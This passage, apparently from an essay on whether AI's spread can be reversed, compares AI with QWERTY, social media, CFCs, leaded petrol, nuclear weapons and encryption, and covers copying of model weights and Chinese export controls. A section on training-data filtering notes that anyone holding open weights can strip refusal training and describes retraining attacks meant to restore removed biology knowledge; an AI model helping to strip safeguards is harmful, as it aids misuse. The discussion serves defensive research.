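Dvorak did poorly in a more careful government test in the 1950s. Ten typists retraining on Dvorak needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Puffert, who had helped David with his research, thinks it is somewhat worse. He cites the design expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than Dvorak's keyboard, and he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typists were trained. But he accepts their main claim, that switching would cost more than it gained.

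People have kept QWERTY for 150 years, but the best evidence suggests they would gain little by replacing it, so its survival is weak evidence of what happens when a technology does serious harm. Computers have also almost eliminated the hardware cost of switching, since anyone can change the layout in a settings menu, but few people have done so.

Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who set up markets in a laboratory and found no case of people staying with an inferior product over time. That counts against the idea that people easily get locked into inferior products. But people in a laboratory don't have to give up years of training to switch, which was the main obstacle in David's account.

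Puffert's best example of costly lock-in is the small coal wagon on British railways. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these wagons as "silly little bobtailed carriages", but they stayed in use until the middle of the century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. Another historian has defended them as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers benefited.

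After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the small wagons soon disappeared. Nationalisation had changed who owned the wagons and who would collect the savings. The cost of changing a technology may therefore come partly from rules that a parliament can rewrite, even when it seems to come from the technology itself.

### Technological momentum

Arthur's model leaves out people who actively defend a technology because their livelihoods depend on it. Thomas Hughes, the historian of electricity, called their combined effect technological momentum. As a large system grows, it gathers machines, buildings, companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools, until it has what Hughes called "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity" (quoted in Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, 2018). An electricity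 system, for example, comes to include engineers with a particular training, banks that have lent against particular power stations, and regulators whose rules assume that training and those stations.

Hughes (1991) describes this reluctance in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, drawing on his research on Elmer Sperry, who developed a gyrocompass for ships. According to Hughes, Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to give up a line of products in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to set up a new business to make a new device. Existing firms would have had reasons to keep making their old products even if every ship's captain had wanted a gyrocompass.

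The essay *Momentum* applies the idea to the car in America. Once most families had cars, builders put up suburbs that people could reach only by car, and cities dismantled their trolley lines. A family that would now prefer the trolley can't choose it. The essay concludes that even political authorities have trouble steering systems of this kind. Another of its examples is the electricity industry, which stuck with huge central power stations although solar power was proving efficient. Solar panels have since become the world's largest source of new generating capacity, which weakens that example.

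A system can also lose momentum. Sovacool and colleagues criticize Hughes's account for stopping when a system reaches maturity, and they add what may come later: builders link it to other systems or give it new functions, outsiders challenge its managers, and it may decline. They give the example of American streetcars, which had tracks, power lines, investors and a trained workforce but were still displaced by the car. Another of their examples is coal, which had powered British industry for two centuries. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. Hughes thought it took something on the scale of a war to break a system's momentum, but other historians put more weight on social movements and regulation, especially when a new technology is available to help.

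These declines took decades and depended on a replacement. We should therefore expect momentum to cause resistance and delay, but not to keep a system in its present form indefinitely.

### Why people use apps they would rather not have

Wide use can also mislead, because people often take heavy use of a product as proof that its users want it and that restricting it would go against their wishes. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested this assumption with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They drew out the policy lessons in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

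They first asked students how much money they would need to turn off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less. A student who asked for too much could miss an offer they would have been happy to take, and one who asked for too little could end up with less than they needed.

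The researchers then changed the situation. In one version, other participants at the same university would also get an offer to quit, so the network would probably shrink. In another, all participants at the university, including the student answering, would quit together. The table gives the average answers of current users.

| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
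| Quit while others also get offers | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The change in sign in the last row is the main result. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. If we value a campus without TikTok at zero, this user is at −$24 with TikTok and would fall to −$79 by quitting alone. The user is better off staying than quitting alone, but would prefer a campus without TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

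Heavy use of a technology is weak evidence of what people want. A student who opens TikTok every day prefers using it to being the only person on campus without it, but she might still prefer a campus where nobody has it. The usual economic method leaves out that second comparison, so it would record TikTok as a benefit of $55 to each user.

Fear of missing out seems to be a large part of why people keep using apps they would prefer not to exist. Among Instagram users who felt that way about the app, 76% named this fear as their main reason for staying, as did 40% of such TikTok users. Students who didn't use the apps were also affected. Of those not on TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have it turned off around them. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% said they would rather live in a world without it.

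The results are less solid for TikTok than the averages suggest. Judging by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without it, but only 33% said in the survey that they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a month's break appeals to people who wouldn't want the app gone for good. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. The participants were all students, who probably worry more than older adults about being left out, and many of them did want the apps. Bursztyn and colleagues think it would probably be undesirable to close the platforms altogether. Some of them have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

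Even so, the experiment weakens the dependence premise. How much people lose by leaving depends on whether they leave separately or together, and leaving became a benefit for some of these students when they could do it together. Platforms can also make it harder to stay away. People without accounts cannot see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. A regulator could forbid such features without closing the platforms, and could also require changes to ranking like those researchers have tested on live feeds.

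### How deeply people depend on AI

AI has spread quickly. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Businesses have adopted it more slowly. Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit.

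These figures count users but don't measure how much those users would lose by stopping. Students stay on TikTok because their friends are there, a pull that chatbots mostly lack. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter gains little from having friends who use the same one, and can type the same request into a competitor's. Popularity helps indirectly, since a provider with more customers has more money for training and attracts more software built around its models, but this is a weaker pull than having all one's friends in one place.

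A firm may depend on AI much more heavily, for reasons closer to Hughes's than to Arthur's. Suppose it has connected AI agents to its accounts, rebuilt its procedures around them and laid off the people who used to do the work. It could probably switch to another provider's model within months, but returning to the old way of working would mean finding and training staff, perhaps for years, while rivals carried on with AI. Firms could therefore come to depend heavily on AI in general, even though most probably depend little on any particular model. Only 16% of employees use AI daily, so most American workplaces don't seem to have reached that stage.

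Individual users can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others liked its warm manner so much that they described losing it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a second attempt to retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understated how attached users were to the model, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Some subscribers protested again, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

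The protests had delayed the withdrawal by about six months. They didn't produce the kind of lock-in Arthur described, because GPT-4o hardly became more valuable to one user when another adopted it. Withdrawing it became easier as people moved to newer models. It was also easier because GPT-4o was a hosted model, so even its most devoted users had no copy to keep running.

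## Which parts of an AI system cannot be taken back

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, its subscribers could have kept the model for as long as they liked. This is the copying premise of the genie argument, and it comes closer than the premises about competition or dependence to describing something that nobody can take back. But only some layers of an AI system are easy to copy.

### From published ideas to finished products

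Published ideas cannot be taken back. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and too many copies now exist for anyone to collect them. New ideas also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. At the low end, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 of the same chips in three years. At the high end, a single chip would be more than enough. A range this wide mostly shows that the rate is poorly known. Governments could still restrict what researchers publish next.

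The people who build models also have knowledge that no authority can confiscate, and they take it with them when they change employers or countries. Peter Barnett suggests that governments wanting to restrain AI could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. That might work while few people can improve on the most advanced models, but it would fail if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate. It would also mean monitoring people who had done nothing wrong.

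Chips are much easier to recover. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, where a government could buy it back or disconnect it. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave few records. Still, a chip is a physical object that can't be in two places at once, which is why proposals to slow frontier AI usually start with chips.

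A provider can switch off a hosted service, but a rival may already have trained its own model on the service's answers, and customers keep the letters and computer programs they made with it.

Whether a developer can cut off the model in a product depends on where the model runs. A customer-service tool that sends each question to a hosted model stops working when the provider withdraws that model, unless the toolmaker has a substitute ready. An app that carries its own copy of an open-weight model keeps working even if the model's developer objects. Customers may not be able to tell which kind of product they have.

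### Why weights are the hard case

Weights are fairly small files. Peter Barnett puts the largest open models at around 1 terabyte. Some of the newest may be bigger, because they have more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers typically store each parameter in half a byte to two bytes, so 2 trillion of them take up 1 to 4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to download over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second.

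Running a model also takes far less equipment than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to Peter Barnett, but can then run on a few. The difference comes from how much text is processed. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Producing one new token takes about 2 × N operations. Training therefore takes about as much computation as producing 3 × D tokens, or three times the number in the training text.

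Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. The same amount of computation would generate about 60 trillion tokens of output, enough for one person to use a million a day for more than 160,000 years. The developer needs thousands of chips to finish training in months, but someone running a copy needs only enough to hold the model's weights in memory, with a little room to spare. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips hold roughly 140 to 290 gigabytes each, so four to eight of them can hold a 1-terabyte model. Serving millions of customers would take many more, so a government that controlled access to chips could limit how widely anyone used a copied model, even if it couldn't prevent all use.

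Sharing weights with only a small group isn't reliably safer. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, which may have prevented some downloads, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already had.

Developers would find it hard to prove that they had deleted a model, even one they never released. During training, they run many copies of the weights on different chips and regularly save snapshots. They can delete every copy they know about, but a suspicious outsider would want evidence that there are no others. Peter Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs would not provide that evidence, because someone might extract the weights from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for a thief. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved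 problem. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle its warheads can at least measure the plutonium, which took large plants to produce, but copying a file uses up no material that they could measure.

He is thinking of rival governments that need to be sure about a model capable of catastrophe. Ordinary regulators often need much less certainty. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. Nobody could prove that every copy was gone, but the company had little to gain from hiding one and risked penalties if it did.

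Some copies that cannot be recalled soon stop mattering. Anyone can still run the original LLaMA, but few people do now that much better models are free. Dangerous capabilities can matter for longer. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be just as harmful five years later, unless vaccines and other defences had improved.

### China's exemption for public technology

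In October 2026 China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

A large model would count as restricted if it met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, applies these conditions to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 would not be, because its developer has kept it closed.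 DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the third condition because it ranks in the top ten. It would also be exempt, because anyone can download its weights.

The commerce ministry said the exemption was meant to encourage open-source development and international cooperation, according to Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry also promised nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases. The draft therefore doesn't show that officials would have tried to control public models if they could. But nobody can recall a released model, so a ban on exporting files that foreigners can already download would achieve very little.

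The draft also treats access to a model differently from possession of it. Chinese companies could let foreigners use a restricted model through a website or an app without an export licence. Installing the same model on computers abroad would generally count as an export, though Xie and Huang report that small versions on users' own devices would not. Beijing could therefore still control models that it can't recall after release. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The copying premise is true of Kimi K3's open version but doesn't yet apply to a successor that exists only on its developer's machines.

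### The case for open release

Permanence is part of what makes open models useful, even though it can make releasing a powerful one seem reckless. A hospital or a university that builds its work around an open model doesn't have to worry that the developer will retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or raise the price. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* adds that anyone can adapt an open model to new uses, independently of the developer's own app.

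Open weights also help safety researchers. Outsiders can examine and alter an open model itself, whereas they can usually study only a hosted model's answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of how to make open models safer, used one of Meta's open models to help build its filter, then released its own models so that others could test the results. It also lists transparency and less concentrated power among the benefits of openness. If only three or four companies can run the best models, everyone else depends on their decisions.

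China also has a strategic reason to release open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China's big technology companies put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, against $350 billion or more from the four largest in the United States. Chinese developers partly make up for this by releasing models that programmers around the world then improve at their own expense. Restraint by one country is therefore less likely to end open releases.

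The risk depends a good deal on how far open models trail closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual gap at six to twelve months, based on studies from 2024. The best open models of late 2026 still seem some months behind, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's place in the world's top ten suggests the gap is not large. If the pattern holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model will appear in a downloadable one within about a year. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws the hosted model has found, and to decide whether the next open release should go ahead.

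### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can limit an open model only before they release it. They usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They reasoned that if a model has never read about a subject, it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

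The researchers tested filtering on biology. A program first searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of the documents passed. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

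The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They gave the models an existing multiple-choice test of knowledge that overlaps with what a weapon-maker might need, rather than asking them to design weapons. The test was flawed because choosing the longest answer every time scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

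On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering still held up, even though this was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

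Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. But a model that is good at explaining could still help if the passage is hard to understand.

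Their models were also nearly 300 times smaller than one with 2 trillion parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training text, and experiments on small models can't rule that out. Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Developers can remove papers on dangerous viruses without much harm to a model's French or algebra, but breaking into computers takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

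So filtering is a promising partial safeguard. It doesn't make a release easier to reverse, but it could reduce the need to reverse one.

### Whether people could forget how to build AI

Even if existing copies survive, building a better model takes people who know how. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged, for nuclear weapons, the usual view that humanity can't unlearn such knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that making a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to do it. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died, and a country that later wanted a bomb would have to relearn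 much of it.

Part of the evidence is that the first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated their task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*. The physicists had understood the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and most of the unexpected work was in building one.

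The countries that copied the bomb had trouble too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, with measurements. Soviet scientists tried to copy it, with Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. In their newspaper article on the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that both countries had to develop the practical skills for themselves.

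Designers still needed those skills after decades of experience. By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they told the two sociologists that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual power was "pretty good". The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

This evidence is persuasive about the importance of skill, but less so about uninvention. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the four years, which is a short time anyway. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. What they call uninvention would therefore delay a determined government, perhaps by several years, but not stop it permanently.

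A further objection is that skills are not automatically lost as people retire. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, so most of today's designers have never seen a design of theirs explode. The laboratories gave them other work, such as maintaining old warheads and comparing computer simulations with past tests. Some knowledge was still lost. In the 2000s the country found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish one type of warhead, because most of the people who knew how had left and had kept few records. The weapons program had money and a reason to recover the skill, and after years of work its engineers learned to make Fogbank again.

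Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a country that gave up its nuclear weapons could make the decision permanent. He describes a spectrum that starts with a government dismantling its warheads but keeping the components and factories. Further along, it closes the factories and lets the expertise fade, and at the far end it might even give up civilian nuclear power. Each step makes rearmament slower and more expensive, but he accepts that no process can rule it out. He also separates a country's capacity to rearm from its intent. A weapons programme needs continual funding, recruitment and political support, so it begins to break down when people stop wanting it.

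Leading AI companies also need continual support, because their engineers learn on the job which data to choose and how to rescue a failing training run, and not all of this gets into papers. If all these companies closed for twenty years, their successors would probably repeat many old mistakes. But they would have much less to relearn than bomb-makers, because AI researchers do most of their work in code, which another team can run without knowing how its writers thought. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model overnight, whereas bomb designers can't set off even a small test explosion without being noticed.

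The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for open weights, because someone who downloads an open model gets the finished product, along with much of the skill that went into it, and needs only a few chips to use it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins its list of what a nuclear state needs with enriched uranium or plutonium, then adds scientists, processing plants, money and a test site. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but the Soviets still had to build it.

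Surviving copies of AI models might also help people relearn what retired experts had known. A capable open model can already explain research papers and write training code, so engineers starting again after a long halt would have help that the Soviet bomb designers lacked. If models become able to do AI research by themselves, as Peter Barnett fears, a surviving copy could make up for even more of that lost knowledge.

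## Technologies that were restricted or withdrawn after they spread

People can stop making something even when they still know how to make it. Any competent chemist could still produce the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, but hardly anyone does. Cases like this test the genie argument directly, because the technology was already in wide use when governments acted.

Technologies that people stopped before wide use are weaker evidence that widespread ones can be restricted. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the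 birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans appear to have held. *Differential Technology Development* attributes this to very low demand. Both episodes show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint, but neither required anyone to close a factory, give up a familiar product or track down copies.

### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Many people and some governments had given up CFC spray cans by 1980, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, but other uses kept growing. In 1985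 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed on in 1987, at first required only a 50% cut in CFC production over about a decade. In March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then found that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

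DuPont gave the new science as its reason, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that it also had a commercial motive. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would open a better market for new chemicals that DuPont and a few others could supply. Company officials thought substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Governments therefore acted before replacements were ready, and the prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop them.

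Most of the Montreal Protocol's effect came from later amendments. According to Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer*, the 1992 version was the first that experts projected would reduce emissions rather than just slow their growth. World production and industrial use of CFCs fell from 1.1 million tons in 1986 to 43,000 tons in 2005 and 63 tons in 2010, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

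The treaty also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so those countries would lose customers instead of gaining them. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, along with financial help. In November 2026 the members agreed to provide $695 million in help over the next three years, $360 million of it new money and the rest carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

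The knowledge of how to make CFCs never disappeared, and some factories resumed making them. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was leaving the atmosphere so slowly that someone had to be releasing more of it. Axios' *UN report* (2023) names factories in northeastern China as the main source. Emissions then fell substantially, but the treaty's scientific panel cautions in its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) that gaps in monitoring make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped. At their 2026 meeting, the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

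Nobody could remove the CFCs already in the air. CFC-12 stays there for more than 100 years on average. Assuming a lifetime of exactly 100 years, the share remaining *t* years after the last emission is e^(−t/100), so 61% would still be there after 50 years. In 2022 scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Recovery may take longer than that. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that about 3.6% escapes, which could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years. Hydrofluorocarbons, used as substitutes, hardly affect ozone, but some are powerful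 greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether restricting ozone-depleting chemicals has worked, because it varies so much with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades, and the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at the peak level they reached in 2000.

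### Leaded petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began selling the mixture in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Five workers at a New Jersey laboratory died in October 1924 after handling the additive, and sales stopped for a time in 1925. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

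Millions of engines already relied on leaded petrol, so the United States phased it out as the cars that used it wore out. Most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and these stop working if lead coats them. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, and carmakers fitted new cars with filler necks too narrow for the nozzles of leaded pumps. Drivers of older cars could still buy leaded petrol.

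The agency then lowered the limit on lead in the remaining leaded petrol. It let refiners that cut lead faster than required sell their unused allowance to slower ones. In 1985, with stronger evidence that lead harmed health, it ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986. Little leaded petrol was still in use on the roads by the time a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

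The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Reducing the lead in petrol probably accounts for most of the fall, although food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder in those years.

Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. Innospec, which made the lead additive in England, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale in Dayton, Ohio. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

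A delay of this length did enormous damage. That is a reason to act earlier, but it doesn't support the genie argument's claim that action is futile.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because governments have restricted them for decades without getting rid of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. Subtracting today's nine nuclear states leaves 22 to 29, or about three quarters. That proportion somewhat overstates how much governments gave up, since those that only considered a bomb had little to abandon.

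South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and announced in 1993 that it had done so. By then the Soviet threat had faded, and the white minority government knew it would soon lose its monopoly on power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet nuclear warheads left on their territory. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has probably made other governments less willing to do the same.

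The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. But the two countries mostly gave up surplus weapons. Each kept enough to destroy the other, so neither lost the military advantage that had led it to build them. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

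In 1946 the United States proposed giving up that advantage through the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to one of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

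Sandberg observes that governments couldn't keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but could restrict the materials, processes and key components, because building a bomb is a large engineering job. He thinks political pressure has done more than law to keep the nonproliferation system in place. Nuclear weapons did spread despite controls, as the founders of Mechanize point out, but to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared.

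### Encryption, machinery and the printing press

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only a weakened form with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. At a similar speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10^24 years.

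Software was much harder to stop at a border than a missile. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which people could legally send abroad, and volunteers later scanned a printed version back into a computer. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. The government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000.

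Because of the controls, companies that sold abroad often shipped weak encryption to foreign customers, and some web servers kept accepting it for years. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it. The controls changed the technology and made ordinary users less safe, without achieving their purpose.

Britain tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament let skilled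 workers leave freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

The ban may have given British manufacturers some time. Slater's American backers had already bought spinning machines they couldn't get to work, so they evidently needed somebody who knew the trade. But one man with that knowledge was enough, and the government couldn't watch every ship.

English governments did better for a while with the printing press, since they wanted to control printing rather than abolish it. From 1557 the Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, had a near-monopoly and could search for illegal presses. A decree of 1637 limited London to 20 master printers. Forbidden books still came in from abroad or from hidden presses, but when the system collapsed in 1641, the number of titles published rose from under 1,000 in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642. The end of licensing explains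 only part of this increase, because the approaching civil war also gave people more to argue about. Parliament brought licensing back, then let it lapse for good in 1695.

The better-known Ottoman ban on printing may be largely a myth. Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive ban and suggests that Europeans may have used the story to explain why they considered the empire backward.

### Why people forget technologies that nobody built

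Maas's survey covers much more than nuclear weapons. Some of his cases are delays, such as investors in England neglecting mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others are projects that governments dropped, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas later described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases and said that many of them still needed much more analysis.

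He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failed attempts to control weapons, while unbuilt technologies become obscure. When people do remember an abandoned project, they often assume it could never have worked.

Suppose that governments and companies seriously considered 100 technologies, built 80 and dropped 20. Historians remember 90% of those built but only 25% of those dropped. The historical record would then include 72 built and 5 dropped, so restraint would seem to occur in about 6% of cases when the true figure is 20%.

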